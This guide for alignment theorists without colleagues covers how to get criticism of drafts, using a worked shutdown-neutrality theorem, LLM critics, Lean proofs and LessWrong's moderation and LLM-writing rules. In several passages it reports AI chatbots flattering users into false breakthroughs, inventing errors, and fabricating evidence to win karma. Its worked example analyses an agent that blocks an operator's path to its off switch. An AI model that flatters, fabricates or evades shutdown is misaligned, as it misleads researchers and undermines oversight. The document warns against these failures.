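# Getting critique on alignment theory without institutional colleagues

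## What a theorist without colleagues is missing

Alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Alignment also has an experimental side, in which researchers train and test existing models and examine their internals. Theorists mostly produce text, such as a definition of a property an AI system might have, a theorem about systems with that property, or an argument that the theorem matters for systems someone will actually build. Agent foundations, the most abstract branch, studies what agents, goals and decisions are, using tools mostly from mathematics and philosophy.

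Some alignment theorists work at AI companies, non-profit institutes or universities. Others live on grants or savings, or do theory in the evenings after a different job. Unaffiliated theorists, meaning those without colleagues in the subject through an employer or university, can read most of what everyone else reads and need almost no equipment. But they are short of people who will look at their work and find what is wrong with it.

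### Why errors survive

Experimenters can discover some of their mistakes without a critic, because their code crashes or their predictions fail. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why alignment researchers get less of this feedback than researchers in most fields. They write mainly about AI agents that do research, but their argument starts from tasks that humans judge badly too. They place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a mathematical result is crisp, because experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it. Working out what a paper implies is fuzzy, and on some fuzzy tasks human judgement is systematically wrong.

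Other sciences have had the same trouble and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers cannot count on recovering in the same way, because the event that exposes an over-optimistic judgement might be the deployment of a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues write that the body of alignment research could currently be mostly correct or mostly incorrect, and that researchers may be unable to tell which.

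Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful about the experimental side of the field, but he sees the difficulty in nearly the same place. He counts mathematics as "normal science" because people have strong, well-established ways of checking it. What he calls conceptual research can't be checked by experiment or formal methods, so evaluating it relies on "just thinking about it". His main examples are philosophy and futurism, where he thinks humanity's record of reaching consensus is much weaker. A typical alignment theory paper has a mathematical core that a competent stranger could check, inside a conceptual argument that nobody can check in the same way. A theorist working alone has to find their own mistakes in that argument.

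### A draft and its four possible faults

Suppose a theorist has a draft of 20 pages. The case is invented, and cut down to its core here. The draft is about an agent that chooses a policy π, a complete plan of action, so as to maximise the expected value of a utility U. Let S be the event that an operator presses the agent's off switch. The theorist calls an agent *shutdown-neutral* if, under every policy, it expects to do equally well whether or not the operator presses:

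E(U | π, S) = E(U | π, not S)

According to the theorem, a shutdown-neutral agent ranks its policies exactly as it would if it knew that the press was coming. In the short proof, a policy's expected value is the average of the two sides of the equation, weighted by the probability of a press. Since the two sides are equal, the average equals either one. The theorist argues in the closing pages that such an agent would accept shutdown because it gains nothing by preventing the press.

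The definition may be wrong. An agent that ignores the switch and carries on after it is pressed can satisfy the equation, because pressing it doesn't affect how well the agent does. But this is exactly the agent the theorist wanted to exclude.

The proof also leaves out the policy that anyone worried about shutdown would ask about first, a policy that includes locking the operator out of the room. Under that policy, the probability of a press is zero, which leaves the left-hand side of the equation undefined, since computing it would mean dividing by zero.

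Even if the theorist repairs both, the theorem may not apply to the real problem. An agent that gains nothing by preventing a press also gains nothing by keeping the switch within reach, so it will take a slightly faster plan even if that plan blocks the operator's way. The systems companies train also may not maximise the expected value of any fixed utility, in which case the theorem would not describe them.

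An earlier author may also have published the same condition under a different name, perhaps with the reason for abandoning it. This happens in neighbouring fields. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article on the field's separation from academia, reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers studying the internals of models tend to "reinvent" existing methods.

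### Who can find which fault

Critique of details covers a work's definitions, proofs, inferences and use of earlier results. Different details need different readers. Someone who has taken a solid probability course could find the division by zero without caring about AI. A reader who has thought about what accepting shutdown should mean would more easily spot the problem with the definition. Only someone who knows the literature, much of which is in blog posts, can say that the idea is old.

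These readers don't have to verify every line. The mathematician William Thurston observed in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that people are usually not very good at checking the formal correctness of proofs but quite good at detecting potential weaknesses in them. An hour from a reader who says "I don't trust page 6" may be more useful than a weekend of line-by-line checking by someone without that instinct.

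Critique of importance asks whether the problem was worth solving. Fewer people are competent to give it, and they disagree with one another. John Wentworth, a self-employed researcher, repeatedly warns about how much they disagree in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), his guide for people who want to do the same work. In a reply under the post, he described a conversation with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluates grant applications. The two guessed that they would rank applications very differently but mostly agree on which ones deserved any money, because each would back a project that made sense on some plausible view, even one he thought was probably wrong. This was only a guess, made when funding was plentiful, but it suggests how to interpret critique of importance. If one expert thinks theorems about shutdown are a waste of time, the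 author learns mainly about that expert's views. The author has good reason to doubt that the problem was worth solving if several experts from different camps cannot name any view on which the theorem would help.

Comments on clarity show where the text confused a reader, either because the reader says so or because they misread it. Almost anyone in the intended audience can provide them, and even a reader who is wrong about the mathematics can show the author which paragraph to rewrite. Thurston once mailed notes on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces to about 1,200 people. He recalled that the replies overwhelmingly called the notes inspiring and beautiful but reported that the seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. Such replies are useful, but they should not reassure an author that the theorem is true.

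### Feedback nobody has to request

People with colleagues get much of this before they have a draft. They describe a half-formed idea over lunch, and someone remembers that a former student tried it or asks what happens if the agent simply locks the door. That question takes ten seconds to ask, and with colleagues, the theorist who wrote the shutdown draft would have heard it before writing 20 pages instead of afterward.

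Thurston explained why such exchanges are so efficient. Within a subfield of mathematics, one person can often convey the solution of a significant problem to another in minutes. The same proof takes an hour to present in a talk, or fills a 15- or 20-page paper that specialists need hours or days to understand. People talking face to face can draw, gesture and interrupt, so they spend the time on whatever needs it most. As a graduate student, Thurston also found that much of the knowledge in his field had no written source. He learned by asking around, for example, that some published theorems were generally known to be false. Someone who has only the documents may unknowingly build on one of those theorems.

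*Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) goes further, arguing that refined definitions, counterexamples and finished proofs all come out of an exchange between the person proving the theorem and an audience. On that view, a theorist working alone lacks part of the process that produces a result, as well as someone to check it afterwards.

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article Thurston was responding to, questioned his picture in their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*. They suggested that his analysis may fit other sciences better than mathematics, which has far more effective tools for establishing reliability. If they are right, a solitary mathematician is somewhat better off than Thurston's essay implies. This helps a solitary alignment theorist less, because those tools can be used to check the proof in the shutdown draft but not the claim that the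 theorem bears on real AI systems.

Thurston was writing from memory. Measurements of how proximity affects feedback have to come from a different trade. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) studied software engineers at a large online retailer, where colleagues must review code in writing before it goes live. Before the pandemic, engineers whose whole team sat in one building received 23.9% more comments than engineers whose teams were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart, a difference of 1.92 comments per program. When the offices closed and everyone worked from home, the difference shrank by 1.47 comments. According to an automated classifier, the lost comments were disproportionately the helpful and well-reasoned ones. Engineers who sat near their teammates also asked more follow-up questions and turned to a wider range of people.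 Having teammates a ten-minute walk away reduced feedback about as much as having them several states away.

These percentages don't estimate what an unaffiliated theorist loses, because theory differs from code and the engineers had to have some of their work reviewed wherever they sat. An unaffiliated theorist has no guaranteed review. The finding that a small obstacle can stop people from asking for feedback applies more readily to theorists.

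Emanuel and colleagues also found that the burden of giving feedback falls on experienced engineers, who give the most of it and wrote less code when they sat near their teammates. Inside a firm, managers expect people to review work when asked, and the firm gets better junior engineers in return. A stranger with a draft can offer an alignment researcher nothing comparable, and Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field without many experts who can provide feedback. Every route to criticism open to an outsider depends on these experts' limited time. Wentworth writes that experienced researchers ignore most posts that they don't find promising, partly because explaining a problem with someone's idea is a lot of work and partly because there is too much to read. He adds that they are much more likely to say what they think if the author writes to them and asks.

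### Working alone, in public

Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and received his first grant for alignment research about a year later. He is enthusiastic about independent research. He argues that nobody has yet found the right way to frame the central problems, so the field needs people who aren't tied to a senior researcher's agenda, and an outsider with unusual training may see what insiders miss.

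The same condition makes criticism harder to get. Wentworth quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the field from its foundations and spent much of each book arguing with rival schools. Similarly, an independent alignment researcher must explain the choice of problem, the tools and the long-term plan before others can engage usefully with the result. Affiliated researchers can rely on the people around them for some of that explanation. Novelty is also harder to judge alone. Wentworth repeats alignment researcher Adam Shimi's remark that people who try to go in a new direction mostly end up in the obvious one that everybody has tried. Wentworth's remedy is to draw on knowledge that others in the field lack. He says an idea built from the usual programming and machine-learning background is still worth writing up, but its author should not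 be surprised to learn that someone has already done it.

Wentworth recommends writing in public as a substitute for talking with colleagues. He suggests posting the intuitions behind the work along with the results, putting examples first, and commenting on other people's posts with questions and attempted summaries, which often get a reply. Connections form slowly this way, especially for people who live far from the San Francisco Bay Area. Feedback can also come with a grant rejection. One researcher commented under Wentworth's post that his first original ideas had turned out to be bad, and that a fund later rejected his grant application but advised him on exactly what was missing.

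Most of this writing happens on two linked websites. LessWrong is a public discussion site where many alignment researchers gather, and the Alignment Forum is an offshoot with restricted membership that shows selected posts on alignment. Readers of both sites cast weighted votes on posts and comments, which add up to a score called karma that users also accumulate. An article in Transformer credits the two sites with detailed, good-faith and quick discussion that traditional venues rarely offer, though it also reports that some established academics have a low opinion of LessWrong. According to the same article, when David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked non-academic safety researchers why they did not publish in conventional machine-learning venues, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A public forum is optional for people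 in that position, but it may be the only place where unaffiliated researchers can discuss their work.

Another independent researcher warned newcomers in a comment under Wentworth's post. He thought it about equally valid to see the two forums as a big tent that welcomes every new idea or as a place where alignment researchers who prefer particular sub-problems and styles of work spend time with each other. He advised people not to tie their self-worth to the reception they get there. If he is right, the shutdown draft's author would learn very little from a lack of replies, since a sound theorem in an unfashionable style could be ignored just as a broken one could.

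## Preparing a draft and testing it with a language model

A theorist who hopes for an hour of an expert's time should first fix the faults they can find without an expert's help. They can do some of this work on their own, and some of the rest with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chat assistants.

### Cutting the shutdown draft down

The first step is to state the main claim in one sentence. For the shutdown draft, the author would probably write "A shutdown-neutral agent will accept shutdown." But the theorem is about how such an agent ranks its policies, so the draft doesn't prove the claim the author most wants readers to remember.

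Next come the assumptions, including those that seemed too obvious to mention:

- The agent maximises the expected value of one fixed utility U.
- Under every policy, the probability of a press is above zero and below one.
- The equation holds for every policy, including those the agent never chooses.
- An agent that gains nothing by preventing a press won't prevent one.
- The AI systems people worry about resemble this agent closely enough.

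Writing down the second assumption reveals the gap in the proof, because a policy that locks the operator out violates that assumption. The author must either restrict the theorem to the other policies or explain what the equation means when a press is impossible.

The author can then mark each claim as proved, assumed or conjectured. The theorem is proved for the restricted set of policies. The claim that the agent will accept shutdown is a conjecture, and it looks weaker when separated from the theorem, because the equation compares a press with no press under a single policy, and an agent that prevents a press has switched to a different policy.

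The author invented the name "shutdown-neutral", so searching for it won't find earlier versions of the idea. Searching for a plain description, such as "same expected utility whether or not the button is pressed", works better and should lead to *utility indifference*, an older term for much the same idea. LLMs are good at matching a description to an established term. A commenter under *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a 2025 LessWrong post by eggsyntax, called related work one of the most productive things to ask them about. "Who has proposed this condition, and what happened to it?" is a better question than "Is this new?", which encourages the LLM to say yes. The author still has to open every paper the LLM lists, since some may not exist.

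The author should now cut the draft to the shortest version that is still specific enough to be proved wrong. In this case, that is half a page with the definition, the theorem, the claim about accepting shutdown and one small example. Suppose the agent has two policies. Under policy A, it walks around the operator, who presses the switch with probability 0.5, and the agent's utility is 10 whether or not the switch is pressed. Under policy B, it takes a shortcut that blocks the way to the switch, which lowers the probability of a press to 0.01, and its utility is 11 either way. Both policies satisfy the equation, so the agent is shutdown-neutral and the theorem holds. But the agent chooses B because B has higher utility, so the operator almost never gets to press the switch. The author can find this counterexample in ten minutes with the half-page version, but might never find it in a 20-page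 draft.

Authors who need to shorten a draft should cut whole topics rather than steps in the argument. Alignment researchers share few assumptions, so a step that seems obvious to the author may be the one a reader needs. If an idea is too rough for this kind of preparation, the author can still share it with a friend, on a chat server, or in a post whose title calls it half-baked, as long as they ask for reactions to the idea rather than a review.

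The last step is to write down what each reader should answer. "Any thoughts?" leaves the reader to guess where the author is unsure. These questions are better:

- For someone who knows probability: is the averaging step valid for every policy the theorem now covers?
- For someone who has thought about shutdown: can you describe an agent that meets the definition and still gets in the operator's way?
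- For someone who knows the literature: has anyone proposed this condition and then dropped it?

Any of the answers could change the draft.

### Flattery and false breakthroughs

The author can put the same questions to an LLM, but should not ask the one that helped develop the idea. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), a LessWrong post written for people whose chatbots had convinced them of something extraordinary, lists the discovery of a new framework for AI alignment among the common symptoms. It attributes the problem to how companies train chatbots. They can train a model against correct answers in some factual domains, including mathematics, but on fuzzier questions they train it mostly on which replies people like. Models are also very good at inferring from a conversation what the user hopes to hear. If this explanation is right, a theorist should be more suspicious when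 a model praises the argument that the theorem matters than when it reports that the algebra is right.

eggsyntax wrote for people who believe they have made a scientific discovery with an LLM's help, and warns that far more of them have fooled themselves than have found anything. The typical case involves a long conversation or a model with its memory switched on, new terminology, elements combined from several fields, and an author with no peer-reviewed work in the area. Several of these describe plenty of honest alignment theorists too. Unanswered messages to experts are on the list as well, and an unaffiliated theorist may get those with a perfectly good draft.

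The post's remedy begins with a model that has never seen the project, ideally through a fresh account, and otherwise with memory and personalisation off. The researcher attaches the document and asks for a critical analysis without saying whose work it is, because models often validate work that users present as their own. Before reading the answer, the researcher decides how much weight to give it. If it is critical, the researcher must resist taking it back to the original model, which will probably argue the criticism away. The new model may also start to flatter once a long discussion has revealed what the researcher wants.

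The second part of the remedy, a preregistered experiment, doesn't suit theory. One commenter objected that scientists often work without experiments or even hypotheses. eggsyntax mostly agreed but feared giving deluded readers an excuse. For pure mathematics, eggsyntax said only that the author probably needs feedback from somewhere else. The two-policy example is the closest thing to an experiment in the shutdown draft, because it could have come out either way.

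A model should not write the draft either. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* points out that a paper written with a chatbot reads the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless, and that experienced readers give up when they recognise the style. LessWrong also tells new users that it doesn't want LLM-written posts from them.

### Asking for objections the author can check

Asking a model for harsh criticism doesn't solve the problem of flattery. According to *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, the words "brutally honest" will make a model severely critical, but a model that criticizes everything is as uninformative as one that praises everything. It is better to ask for something the author can verify without trusting the model, such as a counterexample with numbers, or a quoted sentence with an explanation of why it doesn't follow.

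For the shutdown draft, the request might read: "Here is a definition and a theorem from a manuscript. Find the strongest objection. If you think the definition fails, describe a specific agent that satisfies it but does not accept shutdown. If you think the proof fails, quote the faulty step and give a case where it is false. If you find no serious error, say so." The last sentence matters because a model asked for an objection will usually produce one, even if the draft has no serious error.

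Theorists at Google have used a more elaborate version. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) reports that simply asking a model to check a proof often produces superficial reviews or invented errors. The prompt in its case study told the model to write a review covering only errors and improvements, then to criticise its own findings by verifying each derivation and checking whether each alleged error was real. The model then revised the review and criticised it again. Anyone can type these instructions into an ordinary chat assistant.

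Several independent passes, each in a new conversation, will find more problems than a single pass, but they will also raise more false alarms. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each pass raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding the one critical error. Ten passes then produce about 100 issues to sift, and if the passes are independent, the chance that the critical error is among them is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. More passes don't necessarily exhaust the objections. The Alignment journal, a forthcoming journal for the field, has collected users' experiences with AI review services, and one user found that a service generated new objections each time he ran it.

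The author has to judge each alleged error separately. Suppose one pass produces the objection that the averaging step in the shutdown proof is invalid because the agent chooses the policy while the operator chooses whether to press. The objection is wrong because the proof averages for one fixed policy at a time. Another pass produces the objection that the left-hand side of the equation has no meaning if the policy makes a press impossible. This second objection is correct, and the author can confirm it in one line. Both may be worded with equal confidence, and the first would still be wrong if a third pass repeated it.

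The author can also test how well the model reviews. One research team inserted errors into 120 accepted conference papers, one error at a time, and counted how many an AI reviewer found. The author can run a smaller test by planting a mistake in a copy of the draft, or by submitting a sound proof from a textbook. If the model misses the planted mistake or reports a fatal flaw in the textbook proof, its verdict on the real draft under the same prompt is weak evidence.

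### What the trials found

The strongest evidence for LLM critics is about finding errors in proofs. Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computing time on the harder ones, and examines each segment in separate model calls with the whole paper available. It then merges the reports and searches the web to catch invented papers and theorems. Jayaram and colleagues tested it on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science that contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Given a single request, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors. The tool, running the same model, found 89.7%. In one paper, the model accepted a false claim when given a single request, while the tool refuted the claim with a counterexample.

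Google's researchers both built and tested the tool. They counted only how many known errors appeared in the reports and did not report how many sound steps it wrongly criticized. Their surveys at two leading conferences in the 2026 season, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning, give some idea of how often that happened. Authors at both conferences could run an earlier version of the tool on their papers before submitting them.

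| Authors who said that | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| the feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| the feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| it found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

Nearly half of the STOC authors who replied did not consider the feedback mostly factual, yet almost all of them found it helpful. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025), in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, explain that the STOC authors were experts who could filter out the mistakes. One of them learned of an "embarrassingly simple bug" that the team had missed for months and that made the proof entirely incorrect. People who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the results probably make it look somewhat better than it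 is. Still, an 11.6% rate of serious errors among papers that professional theorists were about to submit is a good reason for a theorist working alone to run a similar check.

That theorist may not have access to the same tool. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, is offering it free, in limited numbers, to authors submitting for 2027, so someone who only posts online doesn't qualify. The realistic alternative is a single request to a good public model, which missed nearly half of the 29 errors.

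LLM critics are weaker at judging whether the work matters. In 2026 the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave each of its 22,977 fully reviewed submissions an AI review alongside the human ones. According to the Alignment journal team's summary, the AI reviews scored higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria in a survey with 5,834 responses. Their largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to +2. But 49.4% of reviewers said the AI had missed things that humans would catch, and the most common complaint in the free-text answers was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact, followed by nitpicking.

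There is some evidence that the models are getting better at overall judgement. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, compared human ratings of a few dozen papers with ratings from several LLMs. The strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, agreed with the human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The sample is tiny and the results are preliminary, but they are in some tension with the claim in *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* that an AI's enthusiasm is totally uncorrelated with the quality of an idea. Part of the difference may be that the Unjournal's models had not been helping the author beforehand. Agreement with human evaluators is also limited evidence of good judgement in a field where the humans disagree about what is worth doing.

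Two randomised experiments measured what people do with AI feedback. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, randomly assigned 31,020 preprints to receive either LLM feedback by email or nothing. The feedback raised the number of revisions in the following month by 12.55%. That is only about five extra revisions per thousand papers, although the average includes authors who never opened the email. The effect was clear among authors with shorter careers and fewer influential papers, and indistinguishable from zero among more established authors. This fits the idea that people with few critics gain most. But the control group got no email, so a reminder about the paper could explain part of the effect, and revisions do not necessarily improve a paper. The models also dated from early 2024.

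*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) tested a system that gave feedback to reviewers instead of authors. At ICLR 2025, it sent private suggestions on 18,946 reviews, mostly asking the reviewer to make a vague comment specific. Reviewers updated 26.6% of those reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. In a blind comparison of 100 reviews in which the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions, two AI researchers preferred the new version 89% of the time. The share of papers accepted did not change significantly. The system had to quote the paper before telling reviewers they had misread it, so it rarely told them this. A theorist can put the same rule in a prompt, though the model will then miss some real objections. A theorist can also use a model to find the vague questions in a list meant for human readers.

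### Tools made for drafts

Refine is a paid service that produces a long report on a paper. The Alignment journal team says a report costs 30 to 50 dollars and takes about 30 minutes, and that people generally consider these reports much better than those of standard chatbots. But the team knows of no systematic independent comparison between such services, or between them and human reviewers, and is unsure whether any of them adds enough beyond what a good prompt provides. The favourable evidence is mostly anecdotal, and much of it comes from economists. A theorist with a long proof might reasonably pay for one report after fixing the problems a free model can find.

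RoastMyPost is a free web tool for checking blog posts. The user chooses from separate checks for facts, fallacies, spelling, links, forecasts and mathematics, and the results appear as comments beside the text. Its developers warn that the rate of false positives is significant and recommend using it to flag possible problems for a person to review. One early user found that it had marked his main thesis as false and cited as proof the arguments he was arguing against. Another said that it called some true statements false and didn't catch errors that needed correcting. The mathematics check handles mainly simple arithmetic, so it would not have found the division by zero in the shutdown draft. A user who tried the tool on philosophical posts found it somewhat useful for seeing how readers might misunderstand him, which is probably its best use for a theorist.

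In *Virtual Comments*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed using an LLM to imitate particular LessWrong users and write the comments they would probably leave on a draft. LLMs could do this because they have absorbed much of the site in training. If even a model can predict a well-known researcher's objection, the author may as well deal with it before posting. Gwern also wanted the model to predict each comment's karma after writing it, so that the system could discard the weak ones. Trial outputs showed that a model aiming for high karma invents evidence, because LessWrong readers reward evidence. A simulated Gwern might report having tried the author's idea a hundred times without success, which would be a devastating comment if it were true. Without building anything, a theorist can ask a chat assistant what a named critic would say about the draft, then check the reasoning in the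 answer and ignore any experience or data it reports.

### What a proof in Lean settles

An author can check the mathematical core of a draft more strictly than any critic could by writing the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a small program to verify every inference. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. The author should confirm that the proof contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, and adds no axioms of its own, which Lean can list on request. A reader who trusts Lean can then skip the proof and read only the theorem's statement. This helps an unknown author, especially now that LLMs can write much of the Lean code.

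The shutdown draft shows what Lean leaves open. For a policy that locks the operator out, the left-hand side of the equation is zero divided by zero. Ordinary mathematics leaves that undefined, but Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, sets any real number divided by zero equal to zero. The equation therefore requires the agent's expected utility when nobody presses to be zero too. Under that condition, the theorem is true even for lockout policies, and Lean will accept it.

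But the definition is now absurd. Adding 5 to the utility of every outcome raises every policy's expected value equally, so it changes none of the agent's choices. Yet a shutdown-neutral agent could no longer count as shutdown-neutral, because the lockout policy would now be worth 5 instead of zero. A theorist who writes the Lean proof by hand will probably notice that something is wrong, because cancelling the probability of a press requires proving that it isn't zero. An LLM may handle the zero case in one line and never mention it.

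Even after the author has excluded lockout policies, Lean can't check whether an agent that meets the definition of "shutdown-neutral" is actually neutral about shutdown. It would verify the theorem, and it would also verify the two-policy example, in which the agent prefers to block the operator's way. A person has to read the definition and compare it with what they mean by an agent that accepts shutdown.

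## Posting on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

A theorist who has cut a draft to half a page and tested it can show it to alignment researchers by posting it on LessWrong, where anyone can open an account. The Alignment Forum shares LessWrong's accounts and database, and everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, so an outsider needs only one account and one version of the text.

### The first submission

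A LessWrong moderator reads every new user's first post or comment before it goes live. Once it is accepted, most users can publish without further human review, although a program checks their posts for LLM text. Accepted posts join the front page's list of latest posts, and new comments appear in its feed of recent discussion, however old the post is. An author who answers a comment a month later therefore brings the post back into view.

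If the moderator rejects the submission, the author usually gets a reason, and the text goes into a public list of rejected posts and comments. The moderators introduced this list in 2023, in *[New] Rejected Content Section*, so that anyone could check their judgement. They argued that newcomers should now be less afraid to post, because the worst outcome was a note from the team. Before, weak posts often went live and drew downvotes from many people. An author who disagrees with a rejection can message the team or raise it in an open thread, a standing page for short contributions.

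The list is also worth reading before posting. A reader who went through it in 2023 found some crank theories, a good deal of fiction and many beginners' questions. Reading the rejected AI posts for half an hour will show a theorist what the moderators often see and which habits to avoid.

The moderators don't seem to publish totals, so the available figures come from comments. One user counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026, or about 18 a day. A moderator wrote that the team gets about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, and linked to 12 from the previous 12 hours. The moderators spend 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting these, or 25 to 75 seconds each, so an author whose draft looks AI-written probably has about a minute to change a moderator's mind. These figures don't give an overall rejection rate, because the 507 include posts by established users and the dozen leave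 out posts rejected for other reasons.

### Why moderators turn AI essays down

When rejecting a post, moderators choose from a list of standard reasons, send the author the prepared explanation for each one they choose, and often add their own message. They rejected one essay for two of these reasons. Under "Insufficient Quality for AI Content," they explained that they get lots of AI essays every day, that most don't make very clear arguments, and that they don't have time to review them all thoroughly. They recommended trying again with "something short and to the point, focusing on your strongest argument" and acknowledged that this differs from academic norms. They also explained that they couldn't tell whether a human had written the text. If they were mistaken, the author could message them and convince them, though they might still not accept the post.

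Neither explanation identifies an error in the argument. A theorist who gets a notice like this learns only that the text didn't persuade a busy reader to continue, which is useful to know. Acceptance doesn't mean that anyone has checked the proof, either.

Moderators' other standard reasons for rejecting a post are that it ignores well-known earlier discussion, that its first paragraphs don't make the main point obvious, and that its inferences don't follow from the premises. The 20-page shutdown draft could have been rejected for all three. It used a new name for utility indifference and left its argument about accepting shutdown until the closing pages, and that argument didn't follow from the theorem.

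The moderators gave fuller advice in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023), when interest in AI was bringing many new users to the site. One of them compared a first post to an admissions essay and said the writer should explain in about three sentences who the post is for, what its core point is and, if possible, what the strongest evidence is. The moderator advised leaving long manifestos until the writer has built some credibility with shorter posts. People whose AI posts had fallen short were advised to do about 16 hours of background reading, spend about four hours on a single sub-question they couldn't yet answer, and then write a post about that work.

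The same moderator began a list of common failures in AI posts. Some authors propose an AI that does nothing, which the moderator called a very expensive rock. This doesn't help because other people will build AIs that do things. Others propose that the AI should do something that sounds helpful in English, without describing how to make sure it does exactly that. The shutdown draft is open to the second complaint even though its definition is an equation, because it doesn't explain how anyone would train a system to satisfy the equation. Readers who have seen many such proposals will ask about that omission.

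The standard also changes with the number of newcomers, as the moderator who wrote *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023) had come to think it should. According to that post, the moderators had until then approved most contributions that were reasonably well written or at least earnest, even ones they thought were bad, and had often downvoted them at the same time. They might therefore reject a theorist's post today that they would have approved in 2022.

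### The rules on LLM text

A theorist who has followed the advice on testing a draft will have pages of LLM output by now, and most of it has to stay out of the post. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) allowed established users to write with an LLM's help if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, and left out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. They were also to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers could not use any AI text. The moderators later admitted that the style rule had amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

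*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced these rules in March 2026. It argued that readers treat a post as evidence of what its author thinks. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, it is a bad answer to say that the author didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, isn't very confident. This would be especially damaging in alignment theory. A reader who asks why a definition covers every policy, and not just the ones the agent might choose, is trying to find out what the author meant, and an author who accepted an LLM's wording may not have meant anything by it.

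LLM output now has to go into a marked block that names the model. The moderators explained in the announcement and in the comments below it what counts:

| What the author did | How to present it |
|---|---|
| Used an LLM to find facts, examples or arguments, then wrote the text personally | Ordinary text |
| Let an LLM change a few scattered sentences | Ordinary text |
| Let an LLM rewrite several sentences in a row or add paragraphs | Marked block |
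| Edited a text that an LLM wrote | Marked block |
| Had an LLM write code | Ordinary code, with no mark |

Because code is exempt, a theorist can include a Lean proof written by an LLM without marking it. If the LLM also explained the proof in English, the author must either mark the explanation or write a new one. Authors can adopt a term that an LLM suggested, but they can't copy whole phrases.

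A program scores each post for signs of LLM writing and automatically rejects those above a threshold. In March 2026, the moderators extended this to established users and announced that they would lower the threshold. The program skips blocks marked as LLM-written, but the moderators warned that they are unlikely to approve a new user's post made up largely of them. A newcomer therefore has a better chance of approval if they write every sentence of their first post themselves.

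Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher on the internals of AI models, was among those who objected. He often dictates a draft, has an LLM turn the recording into prose in his own style, and edits the result. He thought the published rules would have forced him to label several of his popular posts as LLM output, and that readers would see the label as a reason to ignore them. He suggested letting authors indicate on a scale how much an LLM had contributed. Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong administrator, replied that he hadn't had transcription in mind and that transcribed text needs no label if the editing afterwards is light. Other moderators reported that the detector would not have flagged any of the four posts Nanda listed.

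Nanda then proposed a different test, whether authors stand by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator answered that he used roughly this standard but didn't trust people to apply it to their own work. He said established users got it wrong less often than new ones, but still too often. Authors who believe their heavily edited text deserves an exception can ask the team before publishing.

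Other users thought the rules were too vague. In the announcement, the moderators defined "substantially" edited only by saying that they would know it when they saw it. One critic argued that scrupulous authors would give up a useful tool while others kept using it. The critic also cited a study in which a commercial detector gave long human-written essays an average 14.75% probability of being AI-written. That average doesn't show what share of human essays the detector would reject at a given threshold, and the study tested a different product from the one LessWrong's moderators mention. Nobody seems to have published the rate at which LessWrong rejects human writing by mistake. A moderator pointed out that the new policy permits almost everything the old one did, and more.

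One user objected that someone who spends weeks guiding an LLM to a good alignment result must, under the rules, also persuade people to read something with an AI label. The user wanted the site to filter by quality instead of origin. A moderator replied that LLMs couldn't yet do alignment research on their own, and certainly not so easily that most of the work would be an expert checking and writing up the result. He added that if this changed, people would have to rethink much more than a forum's rules. The exchange took place in early 2026, and his reply may not hold for long because it depends on what models can do. For now, a theorist can avoid the problem by understanding an LLM-assisted result well enough to write it up without help.

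### Selection for the Alignment Forum

According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, which the moderators published in 2021, about 50 to 100 members can post and comment on the Alignment Forum without review and promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong. The forum's site still had the same rules in late 2026, on a page now headed *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, and the moderators don't appear to have announced any change. The number of members may be out of date.

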